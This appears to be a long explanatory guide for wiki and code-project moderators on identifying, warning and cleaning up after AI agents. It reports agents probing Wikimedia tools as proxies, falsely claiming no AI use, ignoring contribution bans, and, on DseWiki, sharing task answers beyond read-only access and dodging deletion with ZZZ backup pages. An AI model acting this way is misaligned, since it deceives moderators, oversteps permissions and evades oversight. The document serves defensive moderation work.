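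Editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, on the Administrators' Noticeboard on 19 March. According to The Wikipedian, the account was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles through residential proxies, relays that make traffic appear to come from home connections. It ignored warnings. The account stopped editing after the report, and an administrator blocked it.

The Wikipedian did not list speed among the signs that HermeneuticMind was an agent, and the other signs of automation that moderators learned from older bots were also missing. The account's edits varied, which used to suggest a human because fixed-task bots make the same kind of change on every page. Traffic from a data centre suggests a program, but these edits appeared to come from homes. The remaining evidence was the account's writing and its silence, which also fit a person who pastes chatbot text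 and doesn't answer messages. HermeneuticMind may well have been an agent, but the reported evidence doesn't prove it. The block was reasonable either way, because the same behaviour from a person would also have justified one.

Timing can still help identify an agent in extreme cases. An account that edits for several days and nights without a pause is unlikely to be one person. Very fast editing shows that software is involved, though a person may be approving each change in an editing tool. Slow editing is not evidence of either a person or an agent.

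### Repeated phrases across accounts

Identical wording can connect accounts that have different names and addresses. Reuters reviewed findings from six investigators or groups who had looked for sites besides DseWiki that OpenAI's agents had used. Many searched for strings of data left on DseWiki and found the same strings elsewhere.

The strength of such a match depends on how likely it is to happen by chance. A random string of ten lower-case letters and digits has 36¹⁰ possible values, or about 3.7 quadrillion, so two accounts that post the same one almost certainly got it from a common source. A stock phrase is much weaker evidence, because thousands of unconnected people use the same few models, which tend to give similar answers to similar requests. If two new accounts describe a village in the same polished sentence, their owners may have asked the same chatbot.

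Even an unmistakable match shows only that the text has a common source. One agent may have copied a string that another agent posted, or a curious person may have pasted it somewhere to see what it did. Investigators still need independent evidence linking one of the accounts to its operator. Once they have that, they can use matching text to extend the finding to accounts they could not have attributed separately.

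### Writing style

Editors usually first become suspicious because of the writing style, which everyone can see. Volunteers keep a list of typical features on Wikipedia's advice page about signs of AI writing. In October 2026, the most common included Markdown (formatting code that chatbots use and Wikipedia's pages don't), disclaimers about which sources were available, and vague claims that two things are connected.

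A few traces are close to conclusive. If an article contains a chatbot's remark about its "last training update", a model wrote at least that part. Wikipedia's rule for quickly deleting pages that a model unambiguously wrote covers only the most objective signs, and a high score from AI-detection software does not count as one.

Readers are much less reliable when they can judge only by the prose. The advice page cites three studies from 2025. In one, people did no better than chance. In another, which used German academic theses, readers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In the third, a group of expert readers identified 90% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human ones, while participants who seldom used language models did only slightly better than chance.

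Even the experts would make many false accusations on a site where people write most of the articles. Suppose models wrote 50 of every 1,000 new articles. The experts would catch 45 of them but would also flag about 31 of the 950 human articles, so about 41% of their accusations would be false. Readers as accurate as those in the German study would catch about 28 and wrongly flag 342, so more than 90% of their accusations would be false.

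A different kind of evidence quickly improves these odds. Suppose a reference check finds an invented source in a third of the generated articles and 1% of the human ones. Of the 76 articles the experts flagged, about 15 generated ones would also fail this check, and probably none of the human ones. This is a good reason for Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models to require more than stylistic signs before editors sanction anyone. An invented source is also a violation whoever wrote the article, so editors may not need to determine authorship.

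Detection software does better than chance, but the advice page describes its error rates only as "non-trivial". Universities have the same problem with student essays. The University of Kentucky's guidance for teachers says that detectors vary widely in accuracy and that their performance changes as AI companies release new models. Brown University's guidance adds that the same text may get different results when tested again, and that changes meant to reduce false accusations can let more AI text through. A measured error rate therefore goes out of date fairly quickly. So do the 2025 figures for human readers, who were not judging text from the models of late 2026. Those figures are more useful as a warning about false accusations than as an estimate of how well an experienced editor can recognise AI text today.

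Research cited on the advice page suggests that people are picking up words and habits from language models, so a phrase that was once a sign of a chatbot may now come from someone who reads a lot of chatbot answers.

A perfect detector could establish that a model produced a paragraph, but not whether an agent saved it or a person copied it from a chat window, which is the moderator's main question. Brown University makes the same point about students, that detectors can't determine how they used AI. An article's style is therefore a reasonable basis for checking it closely, but a poor one for treating its author as an unapproved bot.

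### The Wikimedia Foundation's investigation

The Wikimedia Foundation has resources that volunteers lack, including its own server records and a security team. It began looking for agents on its sites after reports that "rogue" agents had tried to break into other websites and use them for unrelated tasks. Its investigation, published on 5 October 2026, concentrated on agents operated by OpenAI, so it doesn't show how many agents other operators were running. Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, announced the results.

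The investigators published a list of the edits they had identified on the Foundation's wikis. Almost all were on test pages, and none were on pages that general readers would see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). A few were more worrying because they changed the settings of a citation tool. The Foundation called these "potentially malicious" and believes the agents were trying to use the tool as a proxy to fetch data from other websites.

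Agents also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, and to use it as a proxy. Other agents, which the Foundation thinks were probably also OpenAI's, used Etherpad to keep notes about their tasks.

By far the largest part of the activity was reading, which would have been almost invisible to a moderator who watched only edits. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) lists millions of automated requests to the Foundation's public interfaces and millions of crawled pages, mostly on the database Wikidata and the media library Wikimedia Commons. The agents also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets researchers and programmers search the database.

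The Foundation found no evidence that agents had compromised its systems or data, or had used its systems to coordinate with one another, as they had on DseWiki.

The Wikimedia Foundation was cautious in attributing the activity to OpenAI, writing that it "believe[s]" OpenAI operated the agents and that the note-takers were "likely" OpenAI's. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*, OpenAI said it was working with the Foundation to review the activity, which neither confirms nor denies the attribution. The attribution is credible, given what OpenAI's agents had done elsewhere, but it remains the Foundation's judgement. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, also reports the Foundation's concern about how much effort the investigation took.

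The link between the queries and an outage is much weaker. The Foundation wrote that they "may have contributed" to a partial failure of the query service in May, and OpenAI has not independently verified that its agents played any part. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

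Wikimedia's engineering ticket *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) describes a fault in the query service that began on 7 May and may be part of the same episode. The engineers initially blamed a group of scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. When they limited the scrapers' requests, fewer queries timed out, but the servers at one data centre kept falling further behind on updates. If this was the same outage, heavy traffic explains the timeouts better than the old data. Even if scrapers caused all the timeouts, someone would still have to work out how much of the traffic was OpenAI's.

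The Foundation published its findings about five months after the outage. A volunteer deciding whether to block an account can't wait that long, and the moderators of a small wiki may have no security staff to ask. Deckelmann wants AI companies to make their agents easy for websites to identify, which would spare volunteers and moderators much of the investigative work.

### Naming an operator

Somebody has to be accountable for an agent, but Wikipedia strictly protects its editors' anonymity. As of April 2024, its harassment policy treats posting another editor's personal information as harassment unless that editor has already chosen to post it on the site. Personal information includes names, employers, email addresses and profiles on other websites, whether or not the details are correct. Administrators can immediately block anyone who deliberately tries to reveal another person's information.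 The rule also protects people who don't edit Wikipedia.

These rules exist because exposure can put an editor at risk away from the site. They also rule out some obvious ways of finding an operator. A moderator may find a programmer's name in an agent's public code, but posting it on the agent's talk page could break the rules. Under the same policy, the community has rejected the idea that editors should "investigate" each other. TomWikiAssist's operator objected to editors' attempts to find out who ran the agent.

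The policy is harder to apply when the agent itself supplies a name for its operator, as TomWikiAssist did. Editors may refer to information that people have posted about themselves and left in place, but it isn't clear that this covers a post by an agent. The operator may have told the agent to publish the name, or may not have known that it would. The name could also belong to someone unconnected to the agent, who would then take the blame for its edits.

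The safest course is to treat the name as an unverified claim about a third party. The policy tells editors not to confirm or deny personal information posted about someone else, because either response helps anyone trying to expose that person. They should remove the information and ask for its deletion from the page's history. This protects the person named, whether or not they are the operator, so moderators don't have to determine if the claim is true.

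Editors can still pursue the matter in private. The policy allows them to email personal information to administrators or the Foundation when it is needed to report certain violations, such as undisclosed paid editing. They should send as little as possible to as few people as possible. The policy's examples don't include running an unapproved agent, so it is unclear whether the exception covers it.

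Much of the conflict disappears if accountability doesn't require a legal name. Wikipedia's bot operators can already answer for their bots under a pseudonym. An operator could confirm responsibility for an agent from an established account without revealing anything else. This is better evidence than a name posted by the agent, because it comes from the person who would have to answer for the edits. But the operator has to come forward, and someone using an agent for spam or propaganda has no reason to.

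Pseudonyms work less well for a code project that needs someone to certify the right to submit code, because a copyright dispute may eventually require a real person. Maintainers can at least refuse a pull request until someone accepts responsibility for it.

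## Warning an agent

Moderators rarely know who runs an account when they first object to its edits, so they write to the account. On Wikipedia they leave a notice or a level 1 warning on the account's talk page, and in a code project they usually comment on the pull request.

### How warnings affect people

Someone who gets a warning may learn a rule they didn't know. They also learn that somebody is watching, so they may expect to get caught next time, and that they could be penalized, for example by losing their account.

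*Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) tested warnings on Twitter in the summer of 2020. The researchers found 27 accounts that Twitter had just suspended and 4,327 followers of those accounts who regularly used hateful language. They divided the followers at random into seven groups, sent six of the groups differently worded public warnings that they might be suspended too, and sent the seventh none. The warnings reduced the share of hateful tweets by 0.7 percentage points from an average of about 7%, or by roughly a tenth, but the effect lasted only a week. Warnings that stressed what users would lose if suspended seemed the least effective, although the differences between versions were small. The researchers suggest that the messages may have made people think about their language without frightening them.

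*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) reports a larger effect, based on 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scores comments for violence and incitement. Above a certain score, it usually deletes the comment and warns the author. Comments just above and just below that score are almost alike, so a sudden difference in what their authors do next is probably due to the deletion and warning. First offenders just below the cut-off had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the following week. Deletion and a warning lowered this by 0.12, or about half.

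These users also posted about a third fewer comments that week, which explains some of the drop in violations. But violations were still down after four weeks, when the drop in commenting had faded. Facebook sent the warning together with the deletion, so the study can't show the effect of the warning alone.

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit, found that users complied more often after a removal notice from a bot than after one from a human moderator. Users counted as compliant if they kept posting and stopped breaking rules. Repeat violations differed little between the two groups, so the difference came mostly from fewer people going quiet after a bot's notice. Bots may also handle simpler violations, which could explain part of the difference. Still, automating the first notice probably does little to reduce compliance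 among human users, and it saves moderators the time of writing to agents that may never answer.

### Which effects carry over to an agent

Yildirim and colleagues list the conditions for a warning to deter someone. The recipient must receive, notice and understand the warning, and it must change what they believe about the consequences of continuing. They must also know how to avoid those consequences. An agent that never loads its talk page doesn't receive the warning. One that does load it may understand the warning and still carry on, because of how agent software presents text to the model.

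*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, handle instructions and other text. The software puts the operator's request and certain instruction files into the model's context as instructions. Anything the agent opens while working, such as a source file or a talk page with a moderator's warning, arrives as tool output, which AI companies train models to rank below instructions.

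An agent that accepts a warning may later lose it, even within one session. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes how agents on long tasks compress their earlier context to make room and can drop instructions in the process.

Being watched or threatened matters to people because they expect to be around when the watcher returns or the threat is carried out. It isn't obvious why either should matter to an agent whose session ends that afternoon, although a model might still respond to threatening words. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) partly tested this in *ScrapeBench*. They asked agents running on six models to scrape, or automatically copy, the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file of directions for automated visitors.

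When the researchers asked only for the page, five of the six agents almost never held back, and Grok held back 11% of the time. When the request included links to the rules, most of the agents opened them, but compliance ranged from only 5% to 42%. Pasting the text of the rules into the request raised compliance to 84% for Claude, 75% for Gemini and 74% for GPT. When the researchers added a warning that the agent was legally required to comply and that failure might break the law, Claude's rate barely changed, at 86%, while Gemini's rose to 86% and GPT's fell to 61%. For these three models, most of the improvement came from putting the rules in the request, where the model treats them as part of its task, and the legal threat had no consistent effect.

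The researchers also gave 180 people a similar choice about whether to scrape each site. They declined to scrape 49% of the prohibited sites with a neutral request and 65% with the legal warning. People opened the terms less often than the agents did, but those who read them complied more often than those who didn't. Participants also declined to scrape 39% of the sites that allowed it. Deciding about each site separately may have made them more careful than they would be at work.

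Threats and signs that someone is watching can still influence the operator, who may be more involved than the agent's behaviour suggests. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that in an experiment with agents on the OpenClaw platform, most apparently autonomous actions involved some human oversight, such as a person noticing a failure or restarting a job. That person might see a warning, or might at least look into why a task had failed.

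### RepoComplianceBench

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (July 2026), by Yang, He and Zhou, who also wrote *To Ban or not to Ban?*, provides the most direct evidence about agents and community rules. It introduced RepoComplianceBench, a test built from 106 real issues in 49 open-source repositories. Each repository had a written rule about AI contributions, and each issue was a simple fault that an agent could plausibly fix. The researchers gave the agent the code as it stood before the fix, with later history removed so that it couldn't look up the answer. The agent had to produce the change and a description for a pull request.

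The rules fell into four types. Some banned AI contributions, so the agent should have refused. Others required it to disclose its use of AI, to run certain checks before submitting, or to hand a particular step to a human. The researchers tested four agents: OpenCode running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In the first condition, each agent worked unaided. In the second, the researchers added a one-sentence reminder to comply with the repository's AI policy to AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents load when they start. In the third, they quoted the rule itself in that file. In the fourth, they waited until an unaided agent had broken the rule, then messaged it once, naming the exact clause and asking it to fix the submission. This condition is the closest to a moderator's warning, except that the agent was certain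 to receive the message.

The table gives the lowest and highest compliance rates among the four agents. The feedback column includes runs that had already complied without help.

| Rule | Unaided | Reminder | Rule quoted | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to contribute | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose AI use | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run required checks | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
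| Hand a step to a human | 0% | no estimate | no estimate | 0–33% |

Unaided agents seldom looked for the rules. They opened the file containing the relevant policy in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), not counting cases where the software had loaded the rule automatically. In 242 of the 248 violations in these runs, the agent never opened the policy. A project that keeps its AI rules only in its contributor guidelines can't assume that an agent has seen them.

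Feedback worked much better than notices at getting agents to follow rules about disclosure and checks. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 4% of unaided runs and 8% of runs with the rule quoted, but it ran them every time after feedback. Quoting the rule helped more with disclosure, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rate from 37% to 77%.

Some of the disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, a competitor's model, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved. Yang and colleagues counted these as violations, which is why GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% on disclosure after feedback. A maintainer who asks an agent what it is should therefore check the answer.

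Bans had the worst results. According to the paper's abstract, agents never refused under any condition, but the results include a few refusals. GPT-5.5 refused once in 30 runs with the reminder and three times in 30 with the ban quoted. After feedback, Claude withdrew 7 of 30 contributions, DeepSeek 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex 2 of 30 and GPT-5.5 none of 30.

With so few runs, zero refusals doesn't prove that an agent never refuses. If an agent refuses with probability *p*, the chance of no refusals in 30 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is 2.5% when *p* is 11.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. An agent that refuses one banned task in ten would score 0 out of 30 about 4% of the time. The results for handing over a step rest on only nine or ten runs per agent, and the 95% interval for 0 out of 9 extends to 33.6%.

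AI companies have since replaced the models in this test with newer ones. Xu and Wu's October 2026 experiment already used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Current rates may therefore be higher or lower. But in RepoComplianceBench, the strongest model was the best at running checks and the worst at withdrawing, so there is little reason to expect that greater capability alone will make agents respect bans.

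### Adding a step and stopping

Yang and colleagues explain the pattern by whether an agent can follow the rule and still finish its task. Disclosure and checks add a step but let the agent finish, while a ban or a required handover means leaving the task unfinished. The researchers suspect that training never rewards an agent for stopping. They conclude that for a ban to work, a project must enforce it from outside the agent, for example with an automatic check that blocks the merge, a required human review, or a bot that closes AI-written pull requests.

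Part of their explanation is that agents readily extend finished work but resist undoing it. This fits the feedback results. But when the researchers quoted the ban in advance, there was no finished work to undo, and three of the four agents still never refused. It seems more likely that the agents gave more weight to the operator's request to fix the issue than to the project's request to stay away.

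The test may also make agents look more defiant than they were. The agents prepared their changes in an isolated copy of the repository, and the researchers counted this as submitting them. An agent could reasonably think it acceptable to write a patch and let its operator decide whether to send it. This objection is weaker after feedback, because the message explicitly asked the agent to withdraw.

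*ScrapeBench* shows that agents can decline a task because of someone else's rule. When the request included the prohibition and the legal warning, five of the six agents complied with the prohibition on 60% to 86% of the sites. So the failure in RepoComplianceBench isn't a general inability to stop. The two tests differ in their models, their tasks and where the prohibition appeared, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

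Still, a community doesn't write the operator's request, and an operator who wants the work done has no reason to mention a ban in it. The operator can also tell the agent to disregard the rules. When Imperial and colleagues did this, compliance fell below 12% for four of the six agents. Claude still refused almost every time, but it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the sites that allowed it, so it was probably reacting to the wording of the request rather than to each site's rules. Even at 86% compliance, 14 in every 100 agents carry on.

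Outside controls have weaknesses too. A bot that closes AI-written pull requests has to recognise them, and an agent that ticks "no AI" may get past it. Automatic tests of the code don't solve this, because a banned contributor can still submit good code. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, Norman (2026) found that most AI pull requests to OpenStreetMap's website project passed its automatic tests. Required human review works even if nobody recognises the agent, but it uses up the reviewers' time, which many bans are meant to protect.

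Few projects seem to have built such controls into a consistent process. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited 50 GitHub repositories. Some had instruction files for agents, but none had a project-wide system that set out what evidence an AI contribution needs and who must check it before it can proceed.

### Where to put a notice and how to word it

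In a code project, the best place for a warning is an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent's software loads the file at the start of every session, so the warning reaches every copy of the agent that works in the repository, even if it doesn't remember an earlier one. Different programs look for different file names, so Yang and colleagues wrote their notice in AGENTS.md and added a one-line CLAUDE.md that imports it.

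These files can strongly influence what an agent does. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one coding convention and the existing code used another. Without further guidance, agents followed the file in 90% of their choices, and Claude Code did so even while pointing out the conflict. But an agent that posts through GitHub's programming interface without opening a copy of the project may never load the file.

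Agents comply less reliably in everyday use. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from real projects against changes that agents had made while the instructions were in force. Agents followed 54% of the instructions every time, 37% never, and 8% some of the time. The evidence for many individual instructions is thin, since half had three or fewer relevant changes. A manual check also found that about three in ten of the scripts used to measure compliance didn't test the instruction correctly. But the split between always and never remained when the researchers kept only instructions with at least five relevant changes. If warnings follow the same pattern, repeating one that an agent has ignored will rarely help.

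The wording of an instruction also affects whether agents follow it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four wordings of the same rule in agents' instruction files, using 86 programming tasks. The rule was to put a short marker in every function the agent added or changed. Claude Opus 5 complied in 78% of runs when the rule was a direct instruction, 77% when it came with a reason, 71% when it began with "Never", and 64% when it began with "If". Claude Sonnet 5 varied much more, complying in 72% of runs with the direct instruction, 36% with "If", and 17% with "Never". Two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, stayed below 21% with every wording.

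DSPy's notice, "If you are an AI agent reading this: do not open PRs", combines the two forms that did worst on Sonnet 5. A direct version might be "Stop here and ask your user to submit this work." This may help, but Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence of each form, and their rule added a step. Better wording is unlikely to make a ban reliable.

Wikis have no equivalent file that an agent's software loads on arrival. A notice on the talk page is worth leaving for human readers and for the record, but the agent is more likely to see text returned by the page or service it is already using. Xu and Wu note that agents act on tool output when no instruction covers the matter, for instance by taking steps suggested in an error message. A wiki could therefore put its notice in the message its software returns when it rejects an edit. The failed edit gives the agent a reason to read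 the message, though an agent with firm instructions to finish may look for another way to make the edit.

### Reaching the operator at the same time

Norman points out that an AI policy is for people and differs from instructions for agents, and adds that documents help only those willing to be helped. A warning to a suspected agent should therefore include a short instruction for the agent to stop and show the message to its operator, and an explanation for the operator of what went wrong, which rule applies and what will happen without a reply. If the account's user page names a responsible editor, moderators should also write to that editor's talk page.

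According to Hora and colleagues, the maintainers of Vitest, a tool for testing JavaScript programs, label a pull request "maybe automated" if it seems to involve no human. The request then closes automatically after three days unless a real person responds. This can bring operators forward without the maintainers having to identify them, and a person whose request was labeled by mistake can keep it open by replying. But an agent can also reply, and may claim to be human. A confirmation from the operator's own established account would be harder to fake.

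The operator could also make the agent more responsive to warnings. In Xu and Wu's experiment, a sentence in the user's instruction file telling the agent to prefer the existing code raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4% to 91%. An operator could similarly write "If anyone objects to your edits, stop and tell me." The researchers didn't test such a sentence, but the agent would receive it as an instruction, unlike a moderator's message. Moderators can require operators to add the sentence before letting an agent continue.

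### When to skip the warning

Whether to warn first depends largely on how much damage the agent can do while moderators wait for an answer. If an agent makes two bad edits a day, moderators can wait a day for a reply and still revert the new edits in a minute. An agent that makes one every second will make 600 in ten minutes, so moderators should stop the edits first and explain afterwards, as Wikipedia's policy already allows for unapproved bots.

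Communities should also stop warning an agent once it has clearly received a warning and continued misbehaving. Wikipedia's four warning levels give a person time to reconsider and show that the consequences are getting closer. A second warning to an agent makes sense only if something has changed, for example if the notice is now in a file the agent loads or a message has reached the operator. Warnings also do little to stop deliberate abuse, because the operator already knows the rule.

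When moderators aren't sure whether an account is an agent and the damage is slow, one warning is still worth sending. On Facebook, a deletion with a warning roughly halved first offenders' violations in the following week, and moderators would lose much of that benefit if they treated every suspicious newcomer as a machine. Some projects have decided that even one message takes too much effort. The maintainers of rqlite, a database, may close careless AI-generated pull requests without comment. This saves them from arguing with a program, but a newcomer whose work merely looks generated won't learn what was wrong with it.

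## Reverting edits and cleaning up

A warning doesn't undo bad edits, so someone still has to repair the pages and keep repairing them if the contributor ignores the warning.

### Undoing one edit, a run of edits or a new page

One bad edit is easy to undo. An editor presses "undo" beside it in the page's history, and the software shows the page without that edit but with any later changes kept. The editor checks the result and saves it. An editor can also open an old version and save it again, which discards every change made since.

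Rollback removes all of an account's consecutive edits to a page with one click and restores the last version by someone else. Administrators have it and can give it to experienced editors. Rollback saves immediately and leaves only a standard edit summary, so Wikipedia mostly limits it to obvious vandalism. Editors may also use it on widespread unhelpful edits by a misguided editor or a malfunctioning bot, provided they explain why somewhere.

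A newly created page has no earlier version to go back to. Any editor can ask for its deletion, but only an administrator can delete it. Deletion hides the page and its history from the public. Administrators can still read both and restore them if the deletion was a mistake.

For mass rollback, an editor runs a script that rolls back every page where a given account made the latest edit. A companion tool lists the pages the account recently created so an administrator can delete them in one batch. Administrators can also label the reverts as bot edits, which keeps several hundred of them from filling the list of recent changes.

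Mass rollback removes an account's good edits along with the bad ones. This matters when the account belongs to a careless person who has also done useful work, but less when it belongs to an agent that writes articles on English Wikipedia, where even accurate generated text breaks the rules.

### Why repair gets harder with time

Suppose an agent adds a false population figure to an article about a village. If the next editor corrects a comma in another paragraph, rollback no longer works because the agent's edit is no longer the latest, but undo still does. If the next editor instead rewrites the sentence containing the figure, the software can't separate the two changes, and someone has to read the article and remove the figure by hand.

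A simple model shows how quickly this happens. If a page gets an average of *r* edits a day at random times, the chance that nobody has edited it after *t* days is e^(−*rt*). Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bad edits, each to a different page that averages one edit every ten days. Rollback could still fix about 905 of them after a day, but only about 50 after a month.

Errors can also spread to other pages. An editor may have used the false figure to calculate the village's population density or copied it into a list of villages. Reverting the original edit doesn't correct the calculation or the list.

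Code projects have the same problem. Version-control software can produce a change that reverses an earlier one, but if later changes touched the same lines, it stops for a person to resolve the conflict. Even when the reversal succeeds, newer code may depend on a function that the reversal removed.

### Edit wars and the three-revert rule

An editor who reverts a change is also disagreeing with it, and the other editor may disagree in turn. A widely cited Wikipedia essay recommends a cycle of "bold, revert, discuss", in which one editor makes a change, another reverts it if they object, and the two then talk. An edit war starts when they keep reverting each other instead of talking.

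Wikipedia's three-revert rule bars an editor from making more than three reverts on the same page within 24 hours, even if each revert undoes different material. An administrator may block an editor who makes a fourth. The rule doesn't entitle anyone to three reverts a day, so administrators can also block people for slower edit wars.

The rule suits an argument between two people over one article. An agent that reverts a thousand editors once each, on a thousand different pages, never reaches the limit on any page. The rule applies to people rather than accounts, so reverts by several copies of an agent under one operator should count together, but an administrator first has to establish that the same operator runs them.

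Editors who clean up after a suspected agent can break Wikipedia's three-revert rule themselves. The rule exempts reverts of obvious vandalism and of edits by people evading a block or ban. An agent's edits may be too plausible and well written to count as obvious vandalism, so an editor who reverts them four times on one page in an afternoon could be blocked. It is safer to ask an administrator to block the account after the first or second revert. If the blocked operator returns under another name, editors can revert those edits without limit.

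### Reverts between Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia's bots undo each other's edits too. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues studied how often this happened in 13 language editions during the site's first decade, 2001 to 2010. They began with 6,627 accounts that had some spelling of "bot" in their names or held official bot status, then checked the user pages and kept 1,549 bots with an identifiable owner. They excluded vandals, defined as people whose every edit had been reverted.

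To find reverts, the researchers calculated a hash for every version of every article. A hash is a short code that is practically unique to a text, so two versions with the same hash are identical. If an article went from version A to B to C and back to A, they counted the last edit as a revert of whoever wrote B. This method works in any language and can cover a whole encyclopedia, but it misses edits that undo only part of an earlier change.

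The table shows four of the 13 editions. It counts only reverts of bots by other bots and of people by other people.

| Edition | Reverts per bot | Reverts per person | Reverts per 1,000 edits, bots | Reverts per 1,000 edits, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 105 | 3.1 | 2 | 79 |
| German | 24 | 2.2 | 4 | 69 |
| Portuguese | 185 | 2.3 | 6 | 66 |
| Arabic | 162 | 2.2 | 11 | 44 |

Per edit, people on English Wikipedia reverted each other about 40 times as often as bots did. Bots had higher totals because they make far more edits. The average English bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average person reverted other people about three times. Portuguese bots made nearly eight times as many reverts per bot as German bots, but one and a half times as many per edit. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that the larger totals didn't mean bots fought more than people.

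Tsvetkova and colleagues based their argument that bots were in conflict more on the pattern of the reverts. Among pairs of English bots where one had reverted the other, 46% had at least one revert in return, compared with 9% of human pairs. Some of these exchanges went on for years, typically with about a month between reverts. Most involved bots that maintained the links between different language versions of an article. The researchers thought that the bots' owners were failing to coordinate because there was no formal way to do so.

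*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) repeated the study and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It estimated that about 0.5% of bot-to-bot reverts on articles, and at most 4%, were part of a genuine conflict. The first study's English data contain roughly 33,000 such reverts. If the same percentages applied to them, roughly 170 to 1,300 would have been part of a genuine conflict, across the whole encyclopedia over ten years.

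The two teams disagreed because they interpreted reverts differently. The first team inferred conflict from who had undone whose edits and when. Geiger and Halfaker also looked at what the bots were doing and what their operators had agreed on. They described the common kinds of bot-to-bot revert in detail, then used patterns in the edit summaries (the short notes saved with each edit) to classify the rest by computer.

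Their main example is Addbot, which removed 146,614 contributions by other bots from English Wikipedia between 5 and 25 March 2013. Wikipedia had just moved its language links to a central database, Wikidata, and Addbot was removing the old links hidden in articles, such as the one from the English article on Japan to the French one. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had asked for permission on 14 February, and the Bot Approvals Group gave it within two days. In a table of reverts, these removals would look like the worst bot fight in the site's history. The first study's data end before this episode, but its method would have counted Addbot's work as conflict.

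Routine maintenance can lead bots to revert each other. Suppose French editors rename an article, and a bot updates the English page's link to match. A month later the French editors change the name back, and a second bot restores the old link. The English page now matches its earlier version, so the second bot's edit counts as a revert of the first, although both links were right when the bots added them. Routine maintenance fits the month-long gaps in the first study better than a conflict between the bots does.

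Reverts can also come from very different kinds of real dispute, which Geiger and Halfaker point out would look much the same in the data. One operator may want to remove images without a proper copyright justification while another wants to keep them. Or both may want such images removed but disagree about what counts as a proper justification. Somebody might even write a bot out of anger to undo a colleague's work.

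Their reading is more convincing because it considers why the bots made the edits. Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which had an interest in the result, but the two researchers published their data and code so that others could check it. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves expected that the reverts they had found had stopped, since Wikidata had taken over the language-link bots' work.

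Moderators should find out what two automated accounts are doing before treating their reverts as a conflict. This is easy with approved bots, whose tasks and operators are on record. Unapproved agents have no such record, and their edit summaries are weaker evidence because a language model can write a reasonable-sounding one for almost any change. Two agents could also be in a real conflict if their operators want opposite things. Neither study shows how often that would happen, because the bots they examined did fixed jobs.

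### DseWiki, May to July 2026

The agents on DseWiki were not fighting over the content of articles. They were using the wiki to leave messages for one another.

DseWiki (Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki) had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It is unrelated to German Wikipedia, despite some descriptions of the incident. The account of the incident comes mainly from four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who later rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

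The agents worked on timed research tasks in several rounds. According to *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, by the news agency dpa-AFX, the time limit dropped sharply after the first round, and some agents got questions that others had already answered. So an agent could save time by finding another agent's answers. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the web.

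Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the agents' first test edits to 11 May, on a wiki's test page. On 24 May, they began posting collections of links on another wiki, DseWiki. Many signed their messages as agents, and about half chose names that suggested a connection with OpenAI.

On 2 June a moderator noticed the pages and cleaned them up. A dormant wiki that suddenly fills with lists of links looks like a target for ordinary spam, so deleting the pages is a sensible response. Ordinary spam programs don't check whether anyone has removed their links.

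Activity then rose steeply, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, an average of one every 46 seconds. The administrator couldn't delete posts as fast as the agents wrote them. Some posts came from an account that impersonated an administrator by using an almost identical name.

By 19 June the agents had noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. One posted that a "cleanup/deletion sweep appears active alphabetically" and directed readers to a page called ZZZDataUSAConstructionWageLive if the current one vanished. Others made backup pages with names beginning with ZZZ, which an alphabetical sweep would reach last. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) adds that some posts gave advice on recovering deleted pages.

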